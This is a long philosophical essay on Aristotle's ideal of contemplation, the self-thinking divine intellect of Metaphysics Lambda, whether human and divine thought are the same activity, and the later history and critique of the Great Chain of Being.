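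Both passages seem to conflict with X.7. If a friend should not wish me to be a god, he presumably should not urge me to make myself immortal either. The conflict is real if X.7 means that people should turn into gods, or that their good belongs to a divine being that happens to live in them. On Nagel's reading, someone might well prefer the good of the highest thing to her own, and Aristotle would have no obvious reason to say that nobody would choose to have every good if it meant becoming someone else.

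But in X.7 Aristotle asks people to become more like a god by doing more of something human beings can already do, not by becoming a different kind of being. The contemplator in X.8 still eats, lives among other people and chooses to act well, so a friend can wish for her to become more godlike in this way without wishing for her to stop existing. (Whether a human and a god do exactly the same thing when they contemplate is a separate question.) Aristotle also doesn't think it is confused to want not to die. In Book III he gives immortality as an example of something people can wish for but can't choose, because it is impossible.

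Identifying a person with their intellect complicates IX.4. Just after saying that nobody would choose to become someone else, Aristotle adds that the thinking part would seem to be each person, "or to be so more than any other element in him". Suppose a woman could lose her body, her memories and her affections, and contemplate for ever. If she is strictly identical with her intellect, she has lost only things that were never her, and IX.4 gives her no reason to refuse. VIII.7 still gives her friends a reason not to wish it for her, because what remained would not be a human being in the sense of X.8. The two friendship passages therefore conflict on the strict reading, but Aristotle's qualification lets him avoid this. If she is her intellect more than she is anything else, but not strictly identical with it, he can agree that her thinking matters most to who she is and still deny that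 she would survive losing everything else.

Alexander's account of *De Anima* III.5 makes her refusal even easier to understand. If the deathless intellect is God, it already contemplates for ever, and its happiness is the good that IX.4 says is no use to anyone else. On Averroes' reading, she would be replaced by an intellect that never belonged to her in particular. Of the three, only Aquinas thinks the deathless intellect is her own, and he thinks it is only part of her.

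Houston argues that the highest kind of friendship is a way of living by the divine element in us. Such friends spend their time in conversation and come to know themselves through each other, which he thinks gives them something like divine contemplation. This fits IX.4, where the person who wishes to keep his own life is above all someone who thinks. It works less well as an account of contemplation in X.7, since friends discuss practical matters, such as whom to marry, as well as the heavens. But if some of a person's best thinking happens in company, it explains why she might identify with her reason and still want to remain human.

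Aristotle doesn't say how far a person can change and still be the sort of being she is. He admits in VIII.7 that nobody can say exactly how unequal two friends can become before the friendship ends, since it can survive a great deal of inequality. There is probably no exact answer for personal change either. A woman who learned to contemplate for six hours a day would still be human, and an intellect with no body, memories or friends would not be, but there are many possible beings in between.

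## What does the divine mind think, and can humans think in the same way?

Aristotle urges people to live as much like a god as they can, so the meaning of his advice depends on what he thinks a god does. He explains this in Book Lambda (Λ), the twelfth book of the *Metaphysics*, where he argues that the motion of the heavens depends on an eternal intellect that thinks about itself.

### From eternal motion to an intellect

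Aristotle believes that there has always been motion. He thinks that only circular motion can continue for ever without a break, and that we can see it in the turning of the outermost heaven, the sphere that carries the stars. In Λ 6 and 7 he asks what keeps it turning.

Aristotle infers that the cause that turns the heaven must be active by its very essence, with no underlying capacity that it could fail to use, as Herzberg explains in *God as Pure Thinking*. If it relied on such a capacity, it might never use it, or might stop using it. Matter is what gives a thing such capacities, so the cause has no matter. It also does not move, because a thing that moves others only when something else moves it is an intermediate link, and Aristotle thinks the series must start somewhere.

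An unmoved thing can cause motion if something wants it. A bowl of water can bring a thirsty dog across a yard without moving. Aristotle says the first mover moves the heaven in this way, as an object of thought and desire. What we have an appetite for may only seem good, whereas rational wish aims at what really is good. He argues the highest object of wish is also the highest object of thought, a simple substance that is wholly active. "The heavens and the world of nature" depend on this principle, in the Logic Museum's English text.

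Modern physics rejects the argument's assumption that continued motion needs a continuing cause, since a rotating body keeps rotating unless something stops it. The assumption that whatever can stop eventually will is doubtful even without physics, because a thing might be able to stop and never do so. Aristotle would answer that he wants to explain why the motion *must* be eternal, but then he needs a reason to think that it must.

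Nothing so far shows that the mover thinks. Herzberg points out that life is only one kind of activity, so the mover's activity might have been unlike any we know. In a fragment of a lost work, *On Prayer*, Aristotle mentions the possibility that god is something beyond intellect. Stephen Menn adds in his draft chapter *IIIg2* that being the best thing would not show that the mover thinks either, since Plato gives no sign that the Form of the Good lives or thinks.

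Menn finds the missing argument in *De Anima* III.4, where Aristotle says that knowledge of a thing is the thing's form, present in the soul without its matter. A builder's knowledge of a house, for example, is the form of the house without the bricks. A thing that never had matter therefore doesn't differ from the knowledge of it. The first mover is an object of thought without matter, so it is itself knowledge, always active, and in that sense an intellect. Charles Genequand, who translated Averroes's commentary on Lambda, objected to Averroes's version of this argument. He said that *De Anima* shows that the intellect is a form separate from matter, not that every such form is an intellect. Menn replies that the mover is also what the heaven thinks about, and that being both separate from matter and an object of thought is enough to make it an intellect.

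They are enough only if knowledge is identical with its immaterial object. A Platonist would say that the number seven has no matter and yet doesn't think. Aristotle can reply that no such number exists apart from the things we count, but that leaves him without an uncontroversial example of the principle.

Herzberg takes Aristotle to be arguing by analogy instead. On this reading, contemplation is the most fully active thing people do, so it gives us the best picture we can have of a being that is nothing but activity. This interpretation needs fewer assumptions, and it justifies describing the mover as a thinker but doesn't prove that the mover is one.

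The activity of intellect is a kind of life, so the mover is alive, and its activity is also pleasure. Aristotle says that its life is like the best life we have, which we have only briefly. He calls it a god because a god is an eternal living being of the best kind. Bordt argues in *Why Aristotle's God Is Not the Unmoved Mover* that it is a god because it thinks, not because it moves anything, and that moving things is no part of its activity. *Aristotle, Metaphysics Λ 9* (2026), by contrast, argues that the god is not wholly an end in itself, because as the origin of eternal motion it is also the efficient cause of all things, which means that it acts on them and is not merely their goal.

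### The other movers and the heavenly bodies

In Λ 8 Aristotle adds many more movers. The astronomers Eudoxus and Callippus had explained the planets' complicated paths by nested spheres, each rotating evenly while the spheres outside it carry it round. Aristotle counts fifty-five spheres, or forty-seven on another reckoning, and assigns a mover to each. It is unclear how many gods this makes. Menn remarks that the movers can't all be "God" with a capital G.

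The stars, the planets, the sun, the moon and the spheres are divine too. Aristotle means these beings when he denies that humans are the best thing in the world. They have bodies, but their bodies never decay and their motion never varies.

Scholars disagree about whether the heavenly spheres think. Menn believes that the heaven has a soul and contemplates its mover without interruption, because it has no passions, bodily needs or fatigue to distract it. Reece doubts this in *Aristotle on Divine and Human Contemplation*. Aristotle also says that plants and even the elements "desire" to share in the eternal, and he can't mean it literally. In *De Anima* III.10, he says that thought moves an animal only when it is practical thought about some good to be gained. So even if a sphere could think, it would not need theoretical understanding to turn. If Reece is right, some of the beings Aristotle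 ranks above humans may not contemplate at all, and would be superior because their activity is everlasting and effortless.

### The puzzles of Lambda 9

According to *Aristotle, Metaphysics Λ 9*, the ancient commentators regarded Λ 9 as the aim of the whole *Metaphysics*. Aristotle begins the chapter by saying that intellect seems to be the most divine thing we know of, but that it is hard to say what it must be like to deserve this description.

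Aristotle argues that the divine mind must think of something. If it thought of nothing, it would be like a person asleep, and he asks what dignity there would be in that.

The god's intellect must also think by its own nature. A human intellect is a capacity that something has to bring into use. If the god's intellect were like this, it would owe its value to whatever made it think. Aristotle adds that such a mind would find it wearisome to think without a pause. The god doesn't get tired, because it is the activity of thinking and has no capacity to keep in use.

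Aristotle then asks what the divine mind thinks about. He argues that it would be absurd for the best of beings to think about just anything, so it thinks about what is most divine. It also never turns to another object, because any change would be for the worse. This last claim assumes that there is a single best object. If two objects were equally good, the divine mind could move between them without loss, as a mathematician can turn from one beautiful proof to another just as beautiful.

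If the best object of thought were something other than the god, that object would be more valuable than the god's thinking. Thinking isn't always good, since a person can think about the worst thing in the world, and some things are better not seen. Aristotle concludes that the god must think about itself, and that its thinking is a thinking of thinking.

Richard Norman, whom Menn quotes, mocked this line of argument in 1969. He pictured a god who looks around for something perfect, finds no rival, and "settles into a posture of permanent self-admiration". Plato had already found a deeper difficulty. In the *Charmides* Socrates asks whether there could be a sight that saw no colours, only itself and other sights. In the *Republic* he criticises people who say the good is knowledge but, when asked what it is knowledge of, can only answer "of the good".

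Aristotle himself raises a similar objection. Knowledge, perception and opinion always seem to be about something else, and about themselves only incidentally. A geometer can notice that she is thinking about a triangle only because she is already thinking about the triangle. Aristotle also asks whether the god is good because it thinks or because it is thought about, if these are different.

Aristotle answers with the principle from *De Anima* III.4 that where there is no matter, knowledge and its object are the same. On Menn's reading, the god is one simple thing that doesn't need a separate object to think about. We call it both "thinker" and "thought" only because we imagine it as a soul like ours. Menn thinks Aristotle knowingly accepts the circular claim that Plato rejected, that the good is knowledge of the good. The claim may not tell us much about the good, but Aristotle thinks it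 is true. This reading answers Norman's joke, because a vain person first has some quality and then admires it, whereas the god isn't good before it is aware of itself. Plato's difficulty remains, since we still can't say what the god understands when it understands itself.

The last puzzle is whether the object of the god's thought has parts. If it did, the god would change as it passed from one part to the next. Aristotle replies that whatever has no matter is indivisible. The god therefore has its good all at once and for ever, whereas composite beings reach theirs only over a period of time.

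Each of these solutions makes the god's thinking less like ours. People sleep, and their intellects begin as mere capacities. The value of their thinking depends on its subject, they are aware of themselves only incidentally, and they must think of one thing after another. Reece lists Jonathan Beere's *Thinking Thinking Thinking* (2010), a study of the chapter, among the works whose arguments imply that human and divine contemplation differ in kind.

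### Does the god know anything besides itself?

Many readers have wanted Aristotle's god to know more than this. Norman pointed out that *De Anima* III.4 describes a human mind as able to "think itself" once it has learned something. There the phrase means only that the mind can think about what it has learned, since it has become the same as its object. Perhaps the god thinks itself in the same sense, by thinking about universal truths. DeFilippo's *The "Thinking of Thinking"* (1995) argues that the god's thought must have some intelligible content. Calling that content the god's "self" doesn't help if the self is only an act of contemplating itself.

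Myles Burnyeat argued that to grasp a first principle is to grasp it as the starting point of proofs, so the object of any intellect, even a divine one, must have distinguishable parts. The god could then understand the intelligible order of the world as a whole. Charles Kahn and Jonathan Lear also think that the object of the god's thought is complex. This reading gives the god a rich intellectual life. It also fits *Metaphysics* I.2, where Aristotle describes wisdom as knowledge of causes and says that a god would have this kind of knowledge.

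But in Λ 9 Aristotle says that the object of divine thought has no parts. Reece therefore finds Burnyeat's conclusion "astonishing", and reports that Beere thinks it faces grave difficulties. Menn objects to Norman that knowledge is identical with its object without qualification only when the object exists apart from matter. Aristotle's favourite example of a form in matter is snubness, which is concavity in a nose. Nobody can understand snubness without reference to noses, or know noses without senses. The god has no senses, so it doesn't know what snubness is, and presumably it knows nothing of horses or people either.

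Plotinus, who founded the school now called Neoplatonism in the third century AD, agreed with Aristotle that the highest intellect is identical with what it knows and never looks outside itself. Yet he thought that it contains all the Platonic Forms, as a single science may contain many others. The identity of thinker and object therefore doesn't show that the god knows only one simple thing. That conclusion depends on the further premise that whatever lacks matter is indivisible. Anyone who doubts this premise can believe in a god that understands everything, as Plotinus did, but this is not the god Aristotle describes in *Metaphysics* Λ 9.

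Sarah Broadie suggested a compromise in which the god thinks of itself as the cause of eternal things. Reece replies that the god would then be thinking of itself in relation to lesser things, which is not the best way for it to think of itself. He explains *Metaphysics* I.2 by proposing either that human and divine wisdom are of two types or that Aristotle is speaking there of a god as people commonly imagine one. Neither explanation is very natural, but Λ 9 is more direct evidence than I.2, and it favours a god that knows only itself.

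Such a god doesn't know that human beings exist. But in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8 Aristotle says that if the gods care about human affairs, they probably love most the people who cultivate their intellects. Reece takes this as an appeal to popular belief, which it would have to be if Aristotle meant the god of Λ 9.

### The argument from the life of the gods

Earlier in X.8, Aristotle uses the gods to argue that human happiness consists in contemplation. He says we all suppose that the gods are supremely happy. They don't spend their time acting justly, because they would look ridiculous making contracts and returning deposits. They don't face dangers bravely. They have nobody to be generous to, and it would be odd for them to have money. Praising them as temperate would be tasteless, since they have no bad appetites to control. Yet everyone supposes that they are alive and therefore active,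 not asleep like Endymion, a young man in Greek myth who slept forever. Once action and production are ruled out, the only activity left for them is contemplation.

Aristotle infers that the human activity most akin to the god's is the happiest. He sees a sign of this in the other animals, which don't contemplate at all and are not happy. He says that happiness extends as far as contemplation does, and that those who contemplate more are happier because they do, since contemplation is valuable in itself.

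The elimination works only if the list of activities is complete, and a god might do something we have no word for. The evidence from animals is also weak. Horses neither contemplate nor keep promises, so an inclusivist could equally use them to show that justice is part of happiness. Aristotle also needs a reason to think that the best activity for a god is a guide to the best one for humans, since he holds that what is good for humans differs from what is good for fishes.

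How much the argument proves depends on whom Aristotle means by "those who contemplate more". If he means both gods and humans, then contemplation is a single activity that gods always engage in, some people sometimes engage in, and horses never do. Reece limits the claim to human beings. He thinks Aristotle is explaining the common opinions that all gods are happy, some humans are, and no animals are. On Reece's account, each kind of happiness depends on its own kind of contemplation, and the human kind only resembles the divine. This reading fits Aristotle's statement that people are happy in so far as they have "some semblance" of the god's activity. But Aristotle also says without qualification that the other animals have no share in contemplation, which suggests that gods and humans share in the same activity.

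### Is contemplation special to human beings?

Whichever reading is right, the gods pose a problem for the function argument. If perception can't be the human function because other animals share it, then contemplation seems to be ruled out too, because the gods share it.

Some scholars, including Nagel, accept this result and treat the best human good as a divine one. Whiting avoids it by combining contemplation with moral virtue, but David Charles objects that she has no principled reason to include contemplation but exclude perception. She could reply that Aristotle restricts the human function to the part of the soul that has reason.

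In 1979 Richard Kraut proposed that "special to humans" means special in comparison with lower forms of life. Contemplation then counts as special to humans, since no plant or animal contemplates, whether or not the gods do. Reece thinks that nobody would find this meaning in the text unless they were already worried about the gods. Howard Curzer objects that Aristotle would have said what he was comparing humans with. This objection seems too harsh, because in the function argument Aristotle mentions plants, horses and oxen, and nothing higher. Kraut's proposal is less convincing for Book X, where Aristotle says that what is proper to each thing is best for it. The fact that oxen can't contemplate doesn't show that contemplation belongs to us more than to the gods.

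Reece denies an assumption behind all these answers, that gods and humans engage in the same type of activity. In his view, activities can differ in type because of what they are concerned with and how, but not because of the organ or material involved. Plants feed through roots and humans through mouths, but both are feeding. Similarly, a bronze circle and a wooden circle are the same shape, while a bronze triangle is a different shape. By this test alone, it would not matter whether a thinker was made of flesh or silicon.

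He then argues that humans exercise theoretical wisdom when they contemplate, but that the unmoved mover can't, because it can neither prove anything nor grasp the first principles of a science. A proof has several parts, and its premises differ from its conclusion, but the mover thinks of one simple thing and never passes to another. A science has several first principles, but the mover can grasp only one object. Humans also need mental images to think, at least while they have bodies, and the mover has no perception to supply them. The heavenly bodies don't have theoretical wisdom either. If thinking explained their motion, a change of thought would change it, but their motion never changes.

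Aristotle calls some animals courageous or prudent, but says that they have these qualities only by analogy with ours. This is good evidence that he would have been willing to say that human and divine contemplation are also alike only by analogy, though he never quite says so.

Kraut considered this answer in 1979 and rejected it. He argued that if we could overcome our limitations and contemplate exactly as the god does, that would be a better kind of contemplation, yet Aristotle would have to advise us against it because it would no longer be special to us. Reece replies that the god *is* its contemplation, so only the god can do what it does. A human being can no more become the god than become someone else, a wish Aristotle discusses in connection with friendship.

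Kraut's other objection is harder to answer. Justice seems to set humans apart better than contemplation does, because the gods have no moral virtues, whereas human and divine contemplation are both activities of reason. Reece denies that the two kinds of contemplation come from a shared power, since the god has no theoretical wisdom. But the less they have in common, the less reason we have to call contemplation the human activity most akin to the god's. Reece can still say that each has an intelligible object, gives the greatest pleasure its possessor can have, and is the main part of its possessor's happiness. These similarities are real but rather slight, given how much Aristotle concludes from them.

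### The case for a single activity

The best evidence that humans and gods do the same thing is in Λ 7, where Aristotle says that the god is always in the good state in which we sometimes are. The obvious reading is that only the duration differs. Michael Bordt defends this view in his commentary on Lambda, and Herzberg describes it as the standard one. This reading makes good sense of X.8, where Aristotle seems to put gods and humans on one scale, and of his remark in X.7 that people contemplate because of something divine in them. It also explains why a person should care about the god's life.

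But Aristotle adds in Λ 7 that it would be even more wonderful if the god's state were better than ours, and that it is. Herzberg argues that "better" can't refer to duration, because "always" already covers that. Someone who thinks gods and humans share a single activity can reply that a champion runs better than a jogger, though both are running. The reply is fair, and Λ 7 alone probably doesn't decide the matter. Λ 9 is harder for this view to explain, because a thought with no parts, no images and no object but itself is not just a better version of what a geometer does with a theorem.

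Menn's account allows a position in between. When someone understands the first mover, the knowledge in her soul is the mover itself, acting on her as the sun does when it shines on someone. The mover contemplates whether or not anyone is thinking about it. So a human being can think of the same object as the god, but she does so only now and then, after years of study, and because something else acts on her, whereas the god has this activity by its essence. This position seems to fit the texts better than either extreme, provided that one accepts that knowledge is identical with its immaterial object. It also applies only when a person is thinking about the divine, and not when a geometer, for example, is thinking about a theorem, which the god never does.

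### Should the god's self-sufficiency be a model for ours?

In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.12 Aristotle asks whether a person who lacked nothing would need friends. He considers an argument that such a person wouldn't. A god needs no friends, and the most self-sufficient person is the one most like a god, so he will need friends least.

Aristotle rejects the comparison. A god is too good to think of anything besides itself, he says, so by the same reasoning a good person would not think about anything. The two differ because our well-being depends on something other than ourselves, whereas the god is its own well-being. A person who tried to copy the god's self-sufficiency would have to give up astronomy and geometry as well as her friends.

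Menn cites the passage as evidence that Aristotle did accept the argument that the god thinks only of itself because nothing else is good enough. Herzberg cites it to support a difference in kind between divine and human thinking. The passage also limits what Aristotle can infer from the gods in X.8, where he concludes that contemplation is the happiest human activity because the gods contemplate. If we can't tell from the god's lack of friends whether we need them, someone could fairly ask why its lack of justice should count against justice.

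Aristotle could reply that he uses the gods in X.8 only to pick out the best of what humans already do. The *Eudemian* argument uses them to take something away from a human life. This distinction is reasonable and lets him keep contemplation in first place. But it means he can't defend a life spent only in contemplation by pointing out that the gods have no one to be generous to. Humans do have such people, and in the *Eudemian* chapter Aristotle concludes that even the most self-sufficient person will want to share his life with friends and enjoy with them the best things he is capable of.

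## Are living things ranked on a ladder from lower to higher?

Aristotle ranks plants, animals, stars and gods, using several measures that don't always agree. Later writers combined his rankings with ideas from Plato into a single ladder of nature (*scala naturae*). In *Aristotle's Ladder, Darwin's Tree*, Archibald says Aristotle made the first surviving attempts in the Western world to order living and lifeless things by complexity.

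### What Aristotle measures

Aristotle says in *The History of Animals* that nature passes "little by little" from lifeless things to animals, so that nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies. Plants seem alive compared with stones but lifeless compared with animals. Some sea creatures could be classed as either plants or animals. The pinna, a large shellfish, lives fixed to one spot, and some creatures of this sort die if detached. *On the Parts of Animals* adds that sea squirts differ only slightly from plants but are more animal-like than sponges. In these passages Aristotle orders things by how much life, perception and movement they have.

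In *On the Generation of Animals*, Aristotle uses a different measure, which is how complete an animal's young are when they leave the parent. He finds five grades:

1. Humans, horses and dolphins bear live young.
2. Sharks and rays form eggs inside the body and then bear live young.
3. Birds and most reptiles lay eggs that are already complete.
4. Other fishes, crabs and octopuses lay eggs that go on growing afterwards.
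5. Insects produce a larva.

Aristotle explains the grades of animals by their natural heat and moisture. More perfect animals are hotter and moister, and a soft lung full of blood is the sign of their heat. But heat alone doesn't determine the order, since he ranks sharks above birds, which he thinks are hotter, because sharks have more moisture.

The scale of birth also conflicts with other scales. Bees are at the bottom of it, yet Aristotle says in *On the Parts of Animals* that they are more intelligent than many animals with blood. He knew that his classes overlapped. Humans and birds both have two feet, but only birds lay eggs, and a viper has no feet but bears live young. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy concludes in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) that Aristotle never tried to rank all organisms in one ascending sequence. Aristotle did, however, give later naturalists the idea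 that it could be done.

### Powers and worth

Ranking living things by what they can do is different from ranking them by their worth. A swan can walk, swim and fly, and a horse cannot fly, but few people would conclude that the swan is the better animal.

Aristotle ranks living things by their worth as well as by their abilities. At the start of Book II of *On the Generation of Animals*, he says that soul is better than body, living things are better than lifeless ones, and existing is better than not existing. A little later, he says that souls differ "in honour and dishonour". In Book I he had said that perception is worth a great deal compared with having no life at all, but very little compared with intelligence. So he can't be defended by saying that he only describes what animals can do.

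Aristotle gives little argument for these judgements, and we should be cautious about them because he also concludes in the same passage that the male principle is better and more divine than the female. His reason is that the father supplies the form of the offspring and the mother supplies only the material. The biology is false, since both parents contribute to the form. Even if it were true, we would still need a reason to think that what supplies form is better than what supplies material.

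Aristotle uses the ranking to explain why mortal kinds continue through reproduction. The judgement that life is better than lifelessness is therefore a reason for trout to exist as well as people, but it doesn't imply that people may treat trout however they like.

### Do plants and animals exist for our sake?

Aristotle comes closest to ranking living things this way in *Politics* I.8, where he discusses how households get their food. He says that nature provides for the young of every species by putting nourishment in the egg or milk in the mother. He infers that, in the same way, plants exist for the sake of animals, and other animals for the sake of human beings. Tame animals are for use and food, and most wild ones are for food, clothing and tools. He concludes that if nature makes nothing incomplete or in vain, it must have made all of them for human beings.

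David Sedley takes this literally and thinks Aristotle's whole view of nature is centred on human beings. Others, including Robert Wardy, reject this reading. They can point out that in his biology, Aristotle nearly always explains a part, such as teeth, by what it does for the animal that has it. One of the few exceptions concerns sharks, whose mouths are on the underside. Aristotle says this gives their prey time to escape, but he adds that it also stops the sharks from overeating. *Intra- and Inter-Species Philia* (2022) calls the *Politics* passage controversial and argues that Aristotle elsewhere recognises friendships between animals of the same species. That shows he didn't think of animals merely as supplies, though he could have recognised these friendships and still thought that animals exist for humans to use.

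Aristotle draws a distinction in *De Anima* II.4 that may reduce the conflict. "For the sake of" can refer to the aim of something or to whoever benefits from it. Oats grow in order to live and reproduce as oats do, and a horse benefits from them. He says in the *Physics* that we use everything as if it existed for our sake, since we too are in a way an end. On this reading, deer exist for us only in the sense that we can make good use of them. But Aristotle makes a stronger claim in the *Politics*, that nature *made* them for us. Sedley seems to be right about that sentence, even if it fits badly with most of Aristotle's biology.

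The argument is poor. A deer that nobody hunts has not lived in vain, because it has eaten, mated and raised its young. The principle that nature does nothing in vain shows at most that deer have some purpose. We could also use Aristotle's reasoning to show that humans exist for the sake of tapeworms, which find nourishment ready for them inside us.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer says Aristotle saw nature as a hierarchy in which creatures with less reasoning ability exist for the sake of those with more. Aristotle may have believed this, but he doesn't argue for it in this passage, where he reasons from the food supply and doesn't mention human intellect.

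### The army and the household

In *Metaphysics* Λ 10, Aristotle asks whether the good of the universe is something separate or lies in its order. He answers that it is probably both, as in an army, whose good lies partly in its order but more in its general, because the order depends on him and he doesn't depend on it. He adds that fishes, birds and plants all have a place in the order of the universe, though not in the same way. They are all connected, and everything is ordered towards one thing.

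Aristotle then compares the universe to a household. The free members are the least at liberty to act at random, because nearly all their actions are prescribed, while the slaves and animals contribute little to the common good and mostly act at random. By the free members he presumably means the stars, since their motion never varies. In this comparison, higher members have more duties to the whole and less freedom to do as they please.

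Sedley reads Λ 10 together with *Politics* I.8 and finds in both a nature that belongs to the world as a whole, but Aristotle doesn't say in Λ 10 that the fishes exist for the free members of the household. The god at the top can't be the one who benefits, because he needs nothing. The chapter supports the idea that lower kinds have a place in a good order, but Aristotle doesn't say there how many fish there should be or whether the order would survive the loss of one kind.

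### How three ideas became one chain

Lovejoy traces the Great Chain of Being to three ideas, the most important of which he finds in Plato. In the *Timaeus*, Plato says that the maker of the world was good, and therefore free from envy, and wanted everything to be as like himself as possible. A world that lacked some kinds of living thing would have been incomplete, so he made sure it had them all.

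Lovejoy uses the name "principle of plenitude" mainly for the claim that every kind of thing that could exist does exist. He also uses it for the claims that the abundance of the world must match the power of a perfect and inexhaustible source, and that the world is better the more things it contains.

The second idea, continuity, is that there are no gaps between neighbouring kinds. Aristotle suggested it from his observations of sponges and sea squirts. It could then be deduced from plenitude, because if a kind halfway between two others is possible, it must exist. The third idea, gradation, is that all things fall in a single order from least to most perfect. Aristotle contributed to this too, with the scale of birth and the nesting powers of soul.

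Together these ideas formed a picture of the universe that, according to Lovejoy, most educated people accepted until the late eighteenth century. In this picture, a chain with an enormous or infinite number of links ran from things that barely exist, through plants, animals and humans, up to God or to the highest creature below God. Each link differed from the next by the smallest possible amount.

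The links above humans were angels, and people took the chain as a reason to believe in them, since a complete world must contain beings more intelligent than humans if such beings are possible. The seventeenth-century physician Thomas Browne found it puzzling that learned men could "destroy the ladder and scale of creatures" by doubting that spirits exist. John Locke thought there were probably far more kinds above us than below, since we are much further from God than from nothing. The young Immanuel Kant placed the inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn above humans, and thought they would see Isaac Newton much as we see an ape.

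### Did Aristotle accept plenitude?

Lovejoy says Aristotle didn't think that everything possible must exist. He quotes Aristotle's statement in the *Metaphysics* that "it is not necessary that everything that is possible should exist in actuality", and another that a thing may have a capacity and not realise it.

Jaakko Hintikka disagreed in *Time and Necessity* (1973). He attributed to Aristotle a temporal version of plenitude, in which everything possible happens at some time. On this reading, the sentences Lovejoy quotes mean only that a possibility need not be realised at every moment. Hintikka relied partly on *Metaphysics* IX.4, where Aristotle seems to deny that we can truly call something possible if it will never be. Aristotle also argues in *On the Heavens* I.12 that anything that exists for ever cannot perish.

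Critics reply with Aristotle's example in *On Interpretation* 9 of a cloak that can be cut up but will wear out first, so that one of its possibilities is never realised. Hintikka could answer that the principle is about kinds of event, and that people do cut up other cloaks, but Aristotle is talking about this particular cloak. In *Necessity, Cause and Blame* (1980), Richard Sorabji limits the principle to things that last for ever. That seems the best solution, because it allows for the cloak and fits Aristotle's remark in the *Physics* that in everlasting things there is no difference between being possible and being.

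Aristotle thinks that species are everlasting, so even the limited principle might mean that every possible species exists at some time. But that would not commit him to everything Lovejoy means by plenitude. Nothing in Hintikka's principle suggests that a world is better for containing more kinds. Aristotle's god doesn't create the world, so it can't explain why there are as many kinds as there are.

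### Plotinus, Aquinas and Leibniz

Plotinus thought that the source of the world explains its variety. According to Lovejoy, he was the first to join the three ideas in one system. Plotinus calls the highest principle the One. It needs nothing, and because it is perfect, it overflows and produces something else, as fire gives off heat. What it produces then produces something lower, and the process can't stop until every possible grade exists.

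Plotinus uses this to explain why the world contains inferior and suffering things. He compares someone who complains about them to a person who blames a painter because not every colour is beautiful, or who wants a tragedy with only heroes. He says it is better for an animal to be eaten than never to have existed. This might console us if the animal could not have existed without being eaten, but a particular deer could easily have lived a long life if the wolves had gone another way. Plotinus's answer explains at most why there are deer and wolves.

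Christian thinkers found the idea both attractive and dangerous. Augustine wrote that if all things were equal, not all things would exist. In the twelfth century Peter Abelard concluded that God could not have made anything other than what he made, and Bernard of Clairvaux included this view in his charges of heresy against Abelard. Thomas Aquinas wanted to affirm the value of variety without denying God's freedom. He argued that no single creature could represent God's goodness adequately, so God made many kinds, each supplying something the others lack.

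Aquinas considers the objection that since an angel is better than a stone, two angels must be better than an angel and a stone. He replies that although an angel considered by itself is better than a stone, a universe with two kinds of thing is better than a universe with one. Leibniz later argued similarly that a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil would make a poor library.

Lovejoy accuses Aquinas of contradicting himself by saying both that God wills the likeness of his goodness to be as complete as possible and that God could have made other and better things. Oderberg (2021), in *Restoring the hierarchy of being*, reads Aquinas more charitably, as saying that creation needs enough variety to represent God's goodness, but not every possible kind. This reading removes most of the contradiction. It also means that we can't prove from the value of variety that any particular kind, such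 as human beings, has to exist.

Leibniz (1646–1716) believed that God chose the best of all possible worlds. He held that this world consists of simple, mind-like substances called monads, each of which represents the whole universe with its own degree of clarity. There is one monad for every degree, and their number never changes. But Leibniz also knew that some fossils came from species that no longer exist, and he came to believe that the universe improves without end. As Lovejoy points out, these views conflict. If a monad's place on the scale makes it the monad it is, it can't move up and remain the same monad. And if all the monads moved up, the lowest degrees would be left empty.

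### What broke the chain

Voltaire says that he admired the chain of being when he first read Plato, but stopped believing in it when he looked closely. He argues that some species have died out and that people could destroy others. "If the rest of the world had imitated the English", he wrote, there would be no wolves left. He adds that we can imagine a creature between the ape and the human being, with intelligence but no speech, but none exists. This argument is weaker than his others, because something we can imagine may still be impossible. He also argues that, apart from revelation, we have no evidence of a hierarchy of spirits above us.

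Samuel Johnson objected, without relying on fossils, that if the chain is continuous, there is room for another grade between any two grades, and so for infinitely many. A human being therefore has no next link above or below, just as there is no next fraction after one half. Such an ordering is consistent, as the fractions show, but it is incompatible with a chain made of links and with a world that contains a limited number of species. Johnson added that the arguments for having every possible kind are equally arguments for having as many of each kind as possible, yet there could obviously be more people than there are.

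The chain was also a depressing idea, because if every evil is needed to make the world complete, nobody can hope to get rid of any of them. Edmund Law, an eighteenth-century bishop, noted that on a strict view a creature could rise to a better place only after the creature already there had fallen.

Many writers kept the chain but spread it out over time. In 1703 the botanist John Ray reported that philosophers were still unwilling to believe that any species of shellfish had been lost, because this would leave the universe incomplete. Others came to think that some kinds existed in the past, others exist now, and more will come, so that plenitude is true only of the whole of history. In 1711 Joseph Addison applied the idea to individuals, describing human souls as rising for ever after death and in time reaching the perfection that angels have now.

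Charles Darwin's theory of evolution damaged the idea of a ladder more than Lovejoy's account might suggest, because it replaced the line with a branching tree. No living species is a stage on the way to another. Humans and sponges, for example, share an ancestor, and both lineages have been changing ever since. Common descent explains the gradual transitions that Aristotle noticed without requiring every intermediate form to exist. We can still rank species by brain size or bodily complexity, but these measures will give different orders, as Aristotle's did.

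### Can we keep the hierarchy without the chain?

Oderberg thinks so, but he keeps only the broad grades of lifeless bodies, plants, animals, humans, angels and God. He gives up ranking every species. The eighteenth-century naturalist Charles Bonnet had put tube worms above moths and eels above water snakes, and Oderberg agrees that such rankings are absurd. He also sets aside the claims that all possible kinds exist and that there are no gaps between them.

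On his view, one kind is superior to another if it has all the other's most general powers, together with further powers that these don't wholly explain. Animals are therefore superior to plants, because they feed and reproduce as plants do and can also perceive. Although most mammals can't fly, bats are not superior to mammals in general, because a bat's wing is a modified mammalian limb.

These results assume, as Oderberg acknowledges, that chemistry doesn't wholly explain how plants live. If it did, plants would not be superior to stones, and the same is true of perception in animals and reason in humans. The results also depend on what counts as a general power. Plants can make food from sunlight and humans can't, but Oderberg counts this as just one way of feeding. That is reasonable, though a critic could say that reasoning is just one way of finding out about the world, and Oderberg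 would need to explain why his grouping is better.

Angels don't fit this part of the definition, since they can't eat or walk. Oderberg adds an alternative condition for kinds that share only some of their powers, or none. One such kind is superior to another if its unshared powers are not found in, or wholly explained by, the other kind or some third kind that it already outranks. An angel's way of knowing without a body meets this condition when angels are compared with humans. The powers that humans have and angels lack do not meet it, because they are animal powers or, like step-by-step reasoning, result from having a body.

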